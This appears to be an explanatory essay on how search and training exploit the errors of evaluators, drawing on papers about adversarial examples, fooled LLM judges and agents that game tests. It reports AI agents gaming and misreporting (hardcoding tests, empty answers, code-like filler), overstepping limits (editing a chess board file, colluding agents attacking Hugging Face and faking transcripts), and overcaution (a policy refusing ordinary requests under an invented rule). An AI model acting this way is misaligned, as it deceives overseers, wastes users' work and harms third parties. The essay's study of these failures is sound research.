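Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) got a much less reassuring result in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They trained a network to generate pictures of a requested class from a list of random numbers, then searched over those numbers for pictures that a classifier got wrong. The generated pictures had no originals to compare with, so five people labelled each one, and the majority decided what it showed.

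The attacked classifiers had strong defenses against small pixel changes. Three were adversarially trained, and the other two had a mathematical guarantee covering any change of up to 0.1 per pixel value.

| Classifier | Success of small pixel changes | Success of searching the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Photographed digits, adversarial training | 59.9% | 84.2% |
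| Faces, adversarial training | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| Handwritten digits, first guarantee | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Handwritten digits, second guarantee | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |

The first column gives the share of existing pictures that an attack could turn into errors. The second covers only generated pictures that the classifier got wrong, and gives the share that people still assigned to the intended class. High numbers in the second column therefore mean that the search produced real errors, not that most realistic pictures are close to an error.

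This also makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Kindermans and Staats. Their confined attack succeeded when started from about 4% of the pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly. That's a low rate for someone who must alter one particular picture, but a searcher who can start from any picture would need only about 25 attempts on average to find an error. An agent has much the same freedom, because every independent draft is a new starting point.

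Song and colleagues explain the attack with the same linear argument that applies to pixels. Suppose a generator takes 100 numbers as input, and the classifier's score for a wrong class changes by one point when any one of them changes by one unit. Moving every number by only 0.1 in the right direction then adds 10 points. Restricting the search to realistic pictures leaves fewer directions to search, but there may still be enough for small effects to add up.

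Most of the pictures do seem to have been clear. Song and colleagues showed five other networks the valid digits that had fooled one network, and they classified between 77% and 95% of them correctly. But the generator was imperfect. In tests with the two guaranteed classifiers, people shown a generated picture next to a real one identified the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors may therefore depend on slightly unnatural details. An agent's policy also imitates its evaluator's training text imperfectly, so it may produce such details too.

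*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that picking the highest-scored of many generated images (best-of-n) is enough to quickly overfit the evaluator's biases, even though every image came from the generator. The paper calls this "verifier hacking" and proposes searching near a starting point instead of across everything the generator can produce.

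### Ordinary text that passes a judge

Language-model judges make large errors on short, unremarkable text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run failed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were rewarding a policy whenever a judge marked its answer as matching a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until they were just stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept marking them as matches.

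They then tested ten such near-empty answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten | Most successful of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
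| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |

Newer judges may be harder to fool this way. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 worthless answers on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. It accepted one on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other 12.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched systematically for such answers. They wanted strings that a policy might plausibly write, so they looked among short continuations that language models consider likely. They measured likelihood with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each position. Their strings had perplexities between 1 and 100. Strings made with a gradient attack on text had perplexities between a million and 100 million, so a policy would practically never write them.

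The tests covered six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions, giving 24 settings. In 22 of these, more than 90% of questions had at least one string, from a large pool, that fooled the judge when it replaced the whole answer. Single strings were much less effective, with a median success rate of 30.3%. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters on competition mathematics, the best string worked on 32.7% of questions, at least one of the best ten worked on 61.5%, and at least one of all 936 worked on 99.85%.

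Many of these strings differed from ordinary prose because they contained formatting marks that normally separate the turns of a conversation, or words announcing a verdict. Li and colleagues removed every string with such features and repeated the test on three judges. The success rate on Omni-Judge, a specialized judge for mathematics, dropped from 30.4% to 1.4%, so filtering out formatting marks would protect it from most of these strings. On Qwen3-30B, the rate dropped only from 98.3% to 94.5%. This judge accepted one everyday word as the entire answer on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. On the third judge, which was trained for grading, the rate was already low and fell only from 1.5% to 1.2%.

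Agents usually submit an actual attempt, which makes a second test more relevant. Li and colleagues gave each judge a short wrong answer with a string added at the end:

| Judge | Questions on which at least one string worked |
|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% |
| Two judges trained for grading | 0% |

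Without the strings, the wrong answers passed at most 2% of the time, so the strings still had an effect. But most judges did much better when they had a definite answer to compare with the reference. The danger is greatest when a search can omit the answer altogether. Few policies do this by default, but they can learn to during training.

### Training without any strings

Li and colleagues tested whether a policy would find these weaknesses on its own. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights against a Qwen3-30B judge, without showing the policy any of the strings. They ran the training ten times with the original judge and ten times with a hardened one, first on competition problems and then on school arithmetic. Each run produced 8,000 outputs, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

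The hardened judge had received extra training on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, many surrounded by untidy text. The other half were wrong answers and strings from the earlier search, all labelled as wrong. Hardening cut the success rate of strings found with other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
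|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, competition problems | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, school arithmetic | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median wrong outputs accepted per run, competition problems | 168 | 40 |
| Median wrong outputs accepted per run, school arithmetic | 86 | 17 |

With the original judge, 88% of the accepted wrong outputs were empty. In one run, the policy wrote fluent, coherent solutions for about 150 steps, then quickly shortened them and was writing nothing by step 170. In the worst run, the judge accepted more than 5,600 wrong outputs.

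The hardened judge almost never accepted an empty output, and the number accepted across all 20 runs fell from 11,594 to 74. The policy's outputs still became very short in 2 of the 10 hardened runs on competition problems. The judge's errors can't easily explain this, so unstable training may have caused part of the original collapse, and the unhardened judge may then have rewarded the policy for staying collapsed.

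Li and colleagues also repeated their search with different random choices. They found 3,954 new strings, and at least one of them fooled the hardened judge on 10% of questions.

A larger policy relied less on the judge's errors. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong outputs, all below the threshold for collapse. The larger policy could solve more of the problems, so it could earn more of its reward from correct answers.

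#### Why testing the judge alone is not enough

Two further judges gave results that the string tests would not have predicted. General-Verifier, which reasons in writing before its verdict, had accepted the strings on less than 4% of questions. Yet all five training runs against it collapsed, and it wrongly accepted about half of all outputs. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, the verifier often generated its own answer while reasoning and approved that.

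Omni-Judge was the most easily fooled by strings appended to a wrong answer, but training against it caused no collapse. The small policy never wrote the formatting marks that fooled this judge.

Whether training exploits an error therefore depends on both the policy and the judge. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a simple formula. If each training step samples N outputs, the policy writes a certain pattern with probability p, and the judge accepts it with probability a, then the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step is

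N · p · a

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that the policy writes only 0.5% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times per step, even though the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the first pattern sooner.

Lyu and colleagues' policy almost never wrote worthless answers, so they first trained it to produce each of the 14 kinds at a controlled rate, between 0.3% and 4% of the training examples. They then trained it against seven judges. In each of the 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest value of N · p · a. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right one in 6 of those runs, and ranking them by how often the policy produced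 them would have done so in 2.

In these runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step took over within 300 steps. In extra runs with only two added patterns, some that started between 0.89 and 1.46 took over, but only after training had exploited the other pattern. At the policy's natural rate, before the added examples, all 14 kinds together would earn less than 0.03 expected rewards per step, even if the judge accepted every one. This fits the three comparison runs without added examples, where no exploitation occurred.

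Rare patterns may only take longer to exploit, though. In the runs with exploitation, halving the expected number of rewards roughly doubled the steps before a takeover. If that relation held down to the natural rate, which is about 70 times lower than the rate of any pattern exploited first, a takeover could take about 20,000 steps. That's far outside the measured range, and Li and colleagues saw collapses within 500 steps without adding any examples. Their policy was smaller and their learning rate much higher, which probably moved the policy away from its initial behavior sooner.

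The difficulty of the problems also mattered. All the exploitation happened on problems that the policy had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on those it had solved five to seven times. The training reinforces answers that beat the average of a group of eight. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, so a worthless answer that passes is reinforced much more strongly when few honest attempts succeed. The second reason for optimism depends on the task, because a search raises its score by improving true quality only where the policy can find good answers often enough.

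### Readable answers that mislead

Longer training can produce fluent, deceptive answers that even judges stronger than the one used in training rate highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 4 to 8 billion weights for up to 1,200 steps on general user requests. They used the grades of a large judge, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality and also to train the smaller judges that rewarded the policies.

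Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against these judges earned nearly the highest possible score from them, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. Bigger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, the standard way to preserve a policy's behavior during training, didn't prevent it either.

Other small judges imitated the large judge by reasoning in writing before scoring. Policies trained against these judges also did well with the large judge, which hid over-optimization in at least one of them. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, cited an invented rule against them, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. True quality had fallen, while scores rose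 from both the small judge and the large judge, the supposed standard of quality.

The trick also worked on a different model, GPT-4.1, in a different format. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 picked this policy's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against the pattern didn't help. The other two base models didn't get the same results, so the outcome depends partly on the policy.

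The large judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who stopped at step 500 might have concluded that these judges were safe to train against. The answers were readable throughout, so a filter for gibberish would have missed them.

### When the policy's habits protect

Sampling from the policy protects an evaluator best when an agent draws a few candidates, picks one, and doesn't train on the scores. Best-of-n makes a rare output at most n times as likely, so at the natural rate Lyu and colleagues measured, 1,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including one of the known worthless answers, and 10,000 have about a 66% chance. These figures assume the rate is the same for every problem. They also exclude the evaluator's errors on ordinary-looking answers, such as a fluent solution with a wrong step. A policy may write such answers often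 enough to matter even among 16 candidates.

Repeated selection erodes this protection, because k rounds of keeping the best of n can multiply an output's probability by up to nᵏ. Five rounds of best-of-10 use only 50 scores but can multiply it by up to 100,000, more than enough to make a one-in-9,200 output common. Each intermediate step must also score well, so empty answers may be hard to reach when the agent builds a solution step by step, and much easier when it repeatedly edits complete drafts.

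Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes which outputs the policy tends to write. If each update raises an output's odds by 5%, an output that starts with a probability of one in 9,200 reaches 50% after about 190 updates. Training can reward only what the policy writes, but the policy doesn't have to write the final exploit at the start. For example, training can first reward slightly shorter answers, then even shorter ones. If nothing ties the search to natural language, it can also end at high-scoring gibberish.

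Before training, developers can sample the policy to measure how often it produces each known pattern, test how often the judge accepts that pattern, and multiply the two rates to estimate the risk. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples for this, about 5% of the outputs of one training run. The estimate predicts only which known pattern the policy will exploit first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often, and a larger policy may find patterns that nobody has identified.

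## Does it matter whether the agent intends to fool the evaluator?

An evaluator gives an output the same score whatever led the agent to write it. If a worthless answer scores 0.95 and no other answer scores higher, the agent submits it, whether it wrote the answer by accident, learned in training to write such answers, or set out to fool the evaluator. Intent matters only if it changes which outputs the agent produces or what else it does.

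Exploitation can happen by chance, without the policy adapting to the evaluator. The policy writes varied outputs, the evaluator overrates some of them, and selection keeps those, as with the wrong cookie solution that scored 0.93. Exploitation is learned when training has made overrated outputs more common, as in the runs where a policy ended up submitting empty answers. Such a policy may have no representation of the evaluator. Exploitation is deliberate when the agent reasons about how the evaluator works and picks an output or other action because it expects the evaluator to misjudge it.

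### When score-seeking does as much harm as an attack

An attacker maximizes only the evaluator's error e, while an agent maximizes the score, q + e, where q is the quality of its work. The agent puts its effort into whatever raises the score most easily, so the harder it is to do better work, the more of that effort goes into raising e.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours. Spending x hours on honest work raises true quality by a√x points, where a is large when honest progress is easy. Spending y hours on features that the evaluator overrates raises the evaluator's error by √y points. The score is highest when another minute adds the same number of points either way, which gives a/(2√x) = 1/(2√y), or x = a²y. The agent therefore spends 1/(1 + a²) of its time on features that the evaluator overrates.

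| Task | Quality gained | Error gained | Error gained by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (a = 3) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Medium (a = 1) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Hard (a = 1/3) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

On the hard task, an agent that doesn't intend to fool the evaluator produces 95% as much error as an attacker. The hours don't have to involve planning and could also stand for the share of training updates, or of edits kept by selection, that raise the error. The example also assumes that exploits leave true quality unchanged, which is generous because an exploit such as an empty answer has no true quality.

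Coding agents behave roughly as the example predicts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming problems and put most of the test cases in a file the agents could read and edit. The evaluator was an ordinary program that ran the tests. On nine problems, the tests reject some correct answers or break the problem's rules, so an honest solution may fail. The table shows the number of problems on which each agent hardcoded test cases, for example by copying expected answers into its program.

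| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in logic puzzles that ask for a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The evaluator, also an ordinary program, checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passes too. To catch such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list doesn't. Across all the models tested, lists passed the original check 40 times in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones.

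Giving a model more time to reason also made lists more common. With GPT-5 mini, the number of lists rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The 10-hour example doesn't predict this, because its split is the same for any number of hours. Perhaps a model at high effort has more time to look for a rule, fail, and settle for something that passes.

These lists look like an exploit learned in training. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained on automatically checked rewards, never produced one. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same base model, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the check that renames the trains. Only the first copy developed a growing gap between its scores on the two checks.

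In at least one case, GPT-5 wrote its list in the form of a rule. It named individual cars, whereas a real rule would name a color or a load. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. But training that rewards answers that look like rules could produce the same text without any intent to hide the exploit, and we can't tell which happened from the output alone.

### Accidents that a program search keeps

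AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs an evolutionary search in which language models edit programs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. Programs frequently raised their scores without making progress on the problem. One participant said that when a search seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

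In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote a new type of list and changed how its length was defined. If the scoring code counts the points in a solution by taking the length of a list, a program could return a list-like object that gives its length as 1,000 but holds only ten points. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring code, but that doesn't prevent this exploit if the scoring code relies on a function that the candidate program supplies. The edit doesn't show whether the language model meant to fool the scoring code or tried a change that happened to raise the score.

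*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which an accident is much more plausible. A language model caches intermediate results for every token of its prompt, which can take up a lot of memory. Poudel and colleagues searched for a program that decides which tokens to drop from the cache. They scored each program by the model's accuracy on a set of long prompts with the reduced cache.

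In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6 in a test where it was supposed to drop 88% of the tokens. That was suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with the full cache. Both programs were keeping every token. The original code sorted the tokens so that the k most important came last, then kept only those. An edit had deleted the few characters that selected them, so the function returned the whole list. The evaluator, an ordinary program, never counted the tokens. With the deleted characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 scored by the best policy that Poudel and colleagues had developed.

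The accuracy figure of 95.6 was correct. The error came from leaving memory savings out of the score, because a program that drops nothing saves no memory, however accurate the model stays.

A longer run had the same problem. After 1,073 steps, its best program was legitimate and scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of their best policy at that level of compression. By step 1,264, a program with the same deletion had replaced it as the best, scoring 95.6, and the search didn't keep the earlier program. Comments in the file marked the deleted part as off limits, but the software didn't enforce this, and the prompt for the language model that wrote the edits didn't mention it. The model was fairly small, with about 32 billion weights, and ran with its reasoning turned off.

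### How one inflated score spreads

In best-of-n search, a developer who notices that the winning output is overrated can use the runner-up instead. In evolutionary search, an overrated output also becomes a parent, so later candidates are derived from it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports its system's settings, which can be used to estimate how fast an exploit takes over the population.

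Their search keeps five populations, called islands, of at most five programs each. For 70% of new programs, the parent comes from the top fifth of the island by score. On a full island, that is one program, so a program whose inflated score ranks first becomes the parent of at least 70% of the island's new programs. If nine in ten of its offspring inherit the exploit, and a full island drops its lowest scorer, the exploit fills the island after five or six new programs.

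The exploit soon spreads to the other islands, because after every 50 programs across the whole search, each island copies its top scorers to its neighbors in a ring. If the copies go in both directions, the exploit reaches all five islands within 100 programs, and from then on the search mostly refines it.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known results are around 2.636. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, some runs reported scores above ten billion. The scorer was again an ordinary program. In other runs, a separate model inspected each program and removed exploits before they could be used to produce new programs. It removed 7.8% of programs on average, or 16.6% when the agents could also read a database of earlier attempts. With only two runs per setting,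 that difference may be due to chance.

The inspecting model found no exploits in programs written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The inspector was also GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it might have missed some. But that model's runs without inspection didn't report any impossible scores either.

Removing exploits helped less than the takeover estimate suggests. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection helped the stronger model, but when agents had no database, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without inspection. When they had a database, the best valid score was slightly lower with inspection. The searches without inspection presumably found their good programs before an exploit took over, or on islands it hadn't reached. Discarding every score above 3, which is clearly impossible for this problem, could also recover those programs afterwards. A cutoff for impossible scores would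 not have caught the cache score of 95.6, because that score was possible.

### A judge overwhelmed by code

Meta's benchmark Gaia2 is an example with a learned evaluator. It gives agents tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. A program grades the agent by comparing its actions with a reference solution. The program requires an exact match for fixed details, such as which email the agent replied to, and passes free text to a language-model judge.

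*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used this grader as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the grader checks only the agent's final message, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. During training, the agent learned to fill that message with text that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted it.

In the example Froger and colleagues print, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most events. It promised an answer in its message, but then wrote a long series of nested "if" and "end if" commands and never named anyone. Its reasoning just before the message was an ordinary plan to count the events for each contact, with nothing about the judge. One example can't rule out deliberate exploitation elsewhere in training, but reinforcement of whatever the judge accepted is enough to explain what happened. The researchers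 stopped the behavior by adding a check on the style of the message.

The grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 ordinary attempts by various models, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. This does not guarantee that it will be accurate on attempts by an agent trained against it.

How an exploit spreads depends only on the scores, so the takeover estimate for program search applies equally to a population of essays that a judge grades. But scoring code that lacks a check fails every time, and a search often finds the flaw in one jump, as with the deleted characters. A judge's mistakes can be a matter of degree. Slightly code-like text may pass slightly more often, which lets training move toward the exploit in small steps. How often programs exploit scoring code is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will exploit judges.

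### Agents that aim at the scorer

Some exploits are hard to explain without intent. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behavior in AI models. Palisade told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they can't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play and hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. Because honest effort gains nothing here, the test is an extreme version of the hard task in the 10-hour example, and its rates are weak evidence of how often agents hack tasks they can solve.

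Investigators saw deliberate exploitation on a far larger scale in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized several projects to fool or tamper with the benchmark's automated scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concludes that they apparently did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

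Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the other agents could learn from the results. By planning experiments and sharing what they found, these agents made use of low-scoring attempts, as a query attack does and best-of-n does not.

However, the agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They mistakenly believed it would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, so they put a lot of work into methods for faking, editing and deleting their own transcripts. How well an agent can target deliberate exploitation depends on how well it understands the evaluator.

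Current models game tasks at very different rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures count behavior regardless of intent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent could as easily have been careless as deceptive.

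These rates don't consistently rise or fall with ability. The stronger model exploited the circle-packing scorer more, but Gabor and colleagues found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited the programming tests less. They caution that these models may still exploit tests on problems harder than those in their benchmark.

### What intent changes

The cache programs, and probably the Gaia2 agent, exploited their evaluators without intending to. An agent's honesty therefore doesn't protect an evaluator from being exploited through selection. Intent can still change how quickly a search finds an exploit, how far the agent can go to use it, and whether anyone finds out.

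An agent that intends to fool the evaluator needs fewer attempts to produce an exploit, because it isn't limited to the answers it would usually give. Sixteen ordinary samples from a small model had only a 0.17% chance of including a known worthless answer. If an agent instead works out an exploit and uses it in 1% of its attempts, sixteen attempts have a 15% chance of including it.

Intent can extend an agent's reach, because an agent with tools can act on more than the text it submits. Selecting among finished answers can exploit only errors in how the evaluator scores those answers. The chess models, by contrast, changed the record of the game, and the ExploitGym agents broke into another company's systems. Training could also teach an agent to tamper with files if it happened to try this and earned a reward, but an agent that understands the scorer can do so without first being rewarded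 for it.

An agent that exploits an evaluator by accident can't report it, because it doesn't know that anything is wrong. It also has no reason to hide the evidence. Poudel and colleagues, for example, found the deleted characters by reading the code. A deliberate exploit may show up in the agent's written reasoning, where a monitor can catch it, unless the agent learns to leave it out. METR quotes written reasoning from agents that found the message board and joined the attack on Hugging Face, but agents in that incident had also looked for ways to fake their transcripts.

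Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore reveal some deliberate exploits, but is unlikely to reveal accidental ones. Counting the tokens that a cache program keeps, or renaming the trains in a puzzle, catches the exploit whether or not the agent intended it.

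## What happens when an agent searches against its own judgment?

A planning agent imagines several plans, estimates how well each would turn out, and acts on the one that looks best. Its own judgment is the evaluator, and choosing the plan with the highest estimate favors plans that the agent overrates. But unlike an outside attacker, an agent that cares about the result has a reason not to fool this evaluator.

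In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that whether an agent looks for plans that fool its evaluator depends on the agent's goal. If its only goal is a high score, it will look for such plans, even if the evaluator is part of its own mind. If it cares about what the score is meant to measure, it has no reason to look for them and will avoid the ones it can recognize.

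### Two children

Turner and Baker imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he cares about. Evaluation-child cares about finding plans that his mother would rate as hard work and good behavior, so he picks the plan that his mental model of her rates highest. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first both children study. Then evaluation-child learns more about his mother, including that she has a crush on the gym teacher. His model of her rates plans slightly higher if they put him near the gym teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he could analyze the model like a piece of code. He might find that writing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes the model return 10 million instead of its usual 8 or 9. An equally intelligent value-child would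 have no reason to write the symbols, because doing so isn't hard work.

The score is true quality plus evaluator error, s = q + e. Evaluation-child wants a high s, while value-child wants a high q. Turner and Baker expect a very capable agent searching a large space of plans to find some with an enormous e. To get evaluation-child to work hard, the mother would need an evaluator with no exploitable errors on any plan he could think of. They think this is about as hard for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for complicated ones, because the difficulty comes from the search. In a follow-up, Turner estimated a roughly 95% chance that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent.

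They also reject a related design in which the agent considers every possible plan and chooses the one its utility function rates highest. Even if such an agent does not want to fool its utility function, its search includes the plans that would, so it is fully subject to the optimizer's curse.

### What counts as optimizing a grader

Turner and Baker call the evaluator a grader and the behavior they warn against grader optimization. Many readers took this term to cover any agent that rates its plans. In December 2022, Turner clarified that it applies only when the grader's output is the main or only quantity the agent optimizes.

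| Grader optimization | Not grader optimization |
|---|---|
| A man's only goal in life is to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun | A man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun |
| Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and studies neuroscience to delude himself better | Bill finds his diamonds gone and works out how to get them back |
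| A trained agent looks for plans that will score highly | Developers score an agent's behavior during training, and it comes to care about something other than the score |

The last row matters for reinforcement learning, because a policy trained on an evaluator's scores may or may not end up pursuing high scores.

The grader doesn't have to exist. An agent could aim for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly after thinking for a while, and look for arguments that would mislead this imaginary Einstein. Misleading a grader is therefore separate from tampering, such as editing the file that holds a score.

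### How caring about the result could help

Value-child can't observe a plan's true quality in advance, so he has to rely on estimates too. Given the same few plans and the same estimates, both children would make the same choice. Any difference has to come from which plans they consider and what they do when they have doubts.

Suppose an agent estimates that plan A will produce 90 diamonds and plan B 60. It trusts the estimate for B, but thinks there is a one in four chance that A would produce only 20. It can act now, or check A first and switch to B if A would produce only 20.

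| | Expected diamonds |
|---|---|
| Choose A now | 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 20 = 72.5 |
| Check A first | 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5 |

An agent trying to get diamonds should be willing to give up as many as 10 of them for the check. If the agent is instead trying to get the highest estimate, it has no reason to check, because its estimate is already 90 and a check could only lower it.

Turner applies the same reasoning to an agent's thoughts. An agent can drop a line of thought if it predicts that the thought will mislead it. An agent that values diamonds won't imagine in detail a superintelligence arguing for a bad plan, because it expects that doing so would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner adds that he himself usually considers at most three plans, rather than searching over every possible plan.

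This protection depends on the agent having the right doubts. If the agent above were sure of its estimate of 90, it would skip the check however much it cared about diamonds. Turner accepts a reader's example of this, in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate, which kills him. Turner claims that value-child may make such mistakes but doesn't seek them out.

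Turner also sketched code for a planner that values diamonds, while warning that it leaves a lot out. The planner starts with an empty plan, samples five changes, adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. This is a stepwise search against the agent's own predictions, and ten rounds can make a particular series of changes up to 5¹⁰ (about ten million) times as likely as sampling alone would. The planner is safe only if it rarely samples badly overrated changes or notices them when it reflects on its predictions.

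### Whose errors count?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that Turner's objections apply specifically to simple, fixed graders that don't account for warning signs, such as a plan seeming "sketchy". A more complex grader could take such signs into account and keep learning, so an agent can have a grader and still reflect on its plans.

Byrnes also pointed out that the agent itself decides what counts as an error. Suppose programmers try to build an agent that values diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs slightly from theirs. The agent finds an easy way to make something that fits its concept but not theirs. The programmers would see this as an exploit, but the agent would see it as a clever way to make a lot of diamonds. Reflection wouldn't stop it, because the agent would check the plan against its own concept.

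This objection can be written as a sum. Let v be how good a plan is by the agent's own values, q how good it is by the designers' standard, and s the agent's estimate:

s − q = (s − v) + (v − q)

An agent that cares about v has a reason to keep the error in its own estimate of v small, but no such reason to reduce the difference between its values and the designers'. By searching for plans with a high v, it may even select those on which the two sets of values differ most.

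After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the narrower definition of grader optimization. He still recommended that developers give up on agents motivated by an evaluator's scores. He had already said that a value-child with bad values would kill you.

Another critic asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds, reward the agent for it, and so teach it to value pictures. To avoid this, they need to judge the agent's behavior correctly during training, so they still need to build a reliable evaluator.

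Turner answered that values can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. One student may care more about grades and another more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. But a single plan that an evaluator greatly overrates can ruin a search for the highest score. The critic was thinking of a different kind of flaw, in which the agent values the wrong thing, as with the pictures.

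A reader who sided with Turner argued that developers of an agent that seeks high scores have to give it the intended goal and also build an evaluator that can withstand it, while developers of an agent that values diamonds only have to do the first. The critic accepted this as a reasonable heuristic but suspected that both requirements come from one problem, the difficulty of judging an AI's plans correctly, and that anyone who solved it could build either kind of agent. The two eventually agreed that neither design is obviously more promising, though Turner's defender still preferred the agent with its own values.

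### Does every useful agent optimize an internal evaluation?

Several readers doubted that a capable agent could do without an internal grader. One thought that human brains choose plans roughly the way Turner and Baker warn against, but Turner strongly disagreed.

A later comment separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent does whatever its internal evaluation favors, which is nearly a tautology, like saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that an agent thinks about its own evaluation and acts to make the result high, which is true of a hedonist who plans around feeling good but not of most people. Turner replied that he saw no disagreement and had no objection to agents that fit only the first claim.

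The clarified argument is compatible with any kind of internal evaluation, as long as the agent's goal isn't a high evaluation. But an agent that chooses plans by an internal evaluation is subject to the optimizer's curse, even if it doesn't try to find plans that it overrates.

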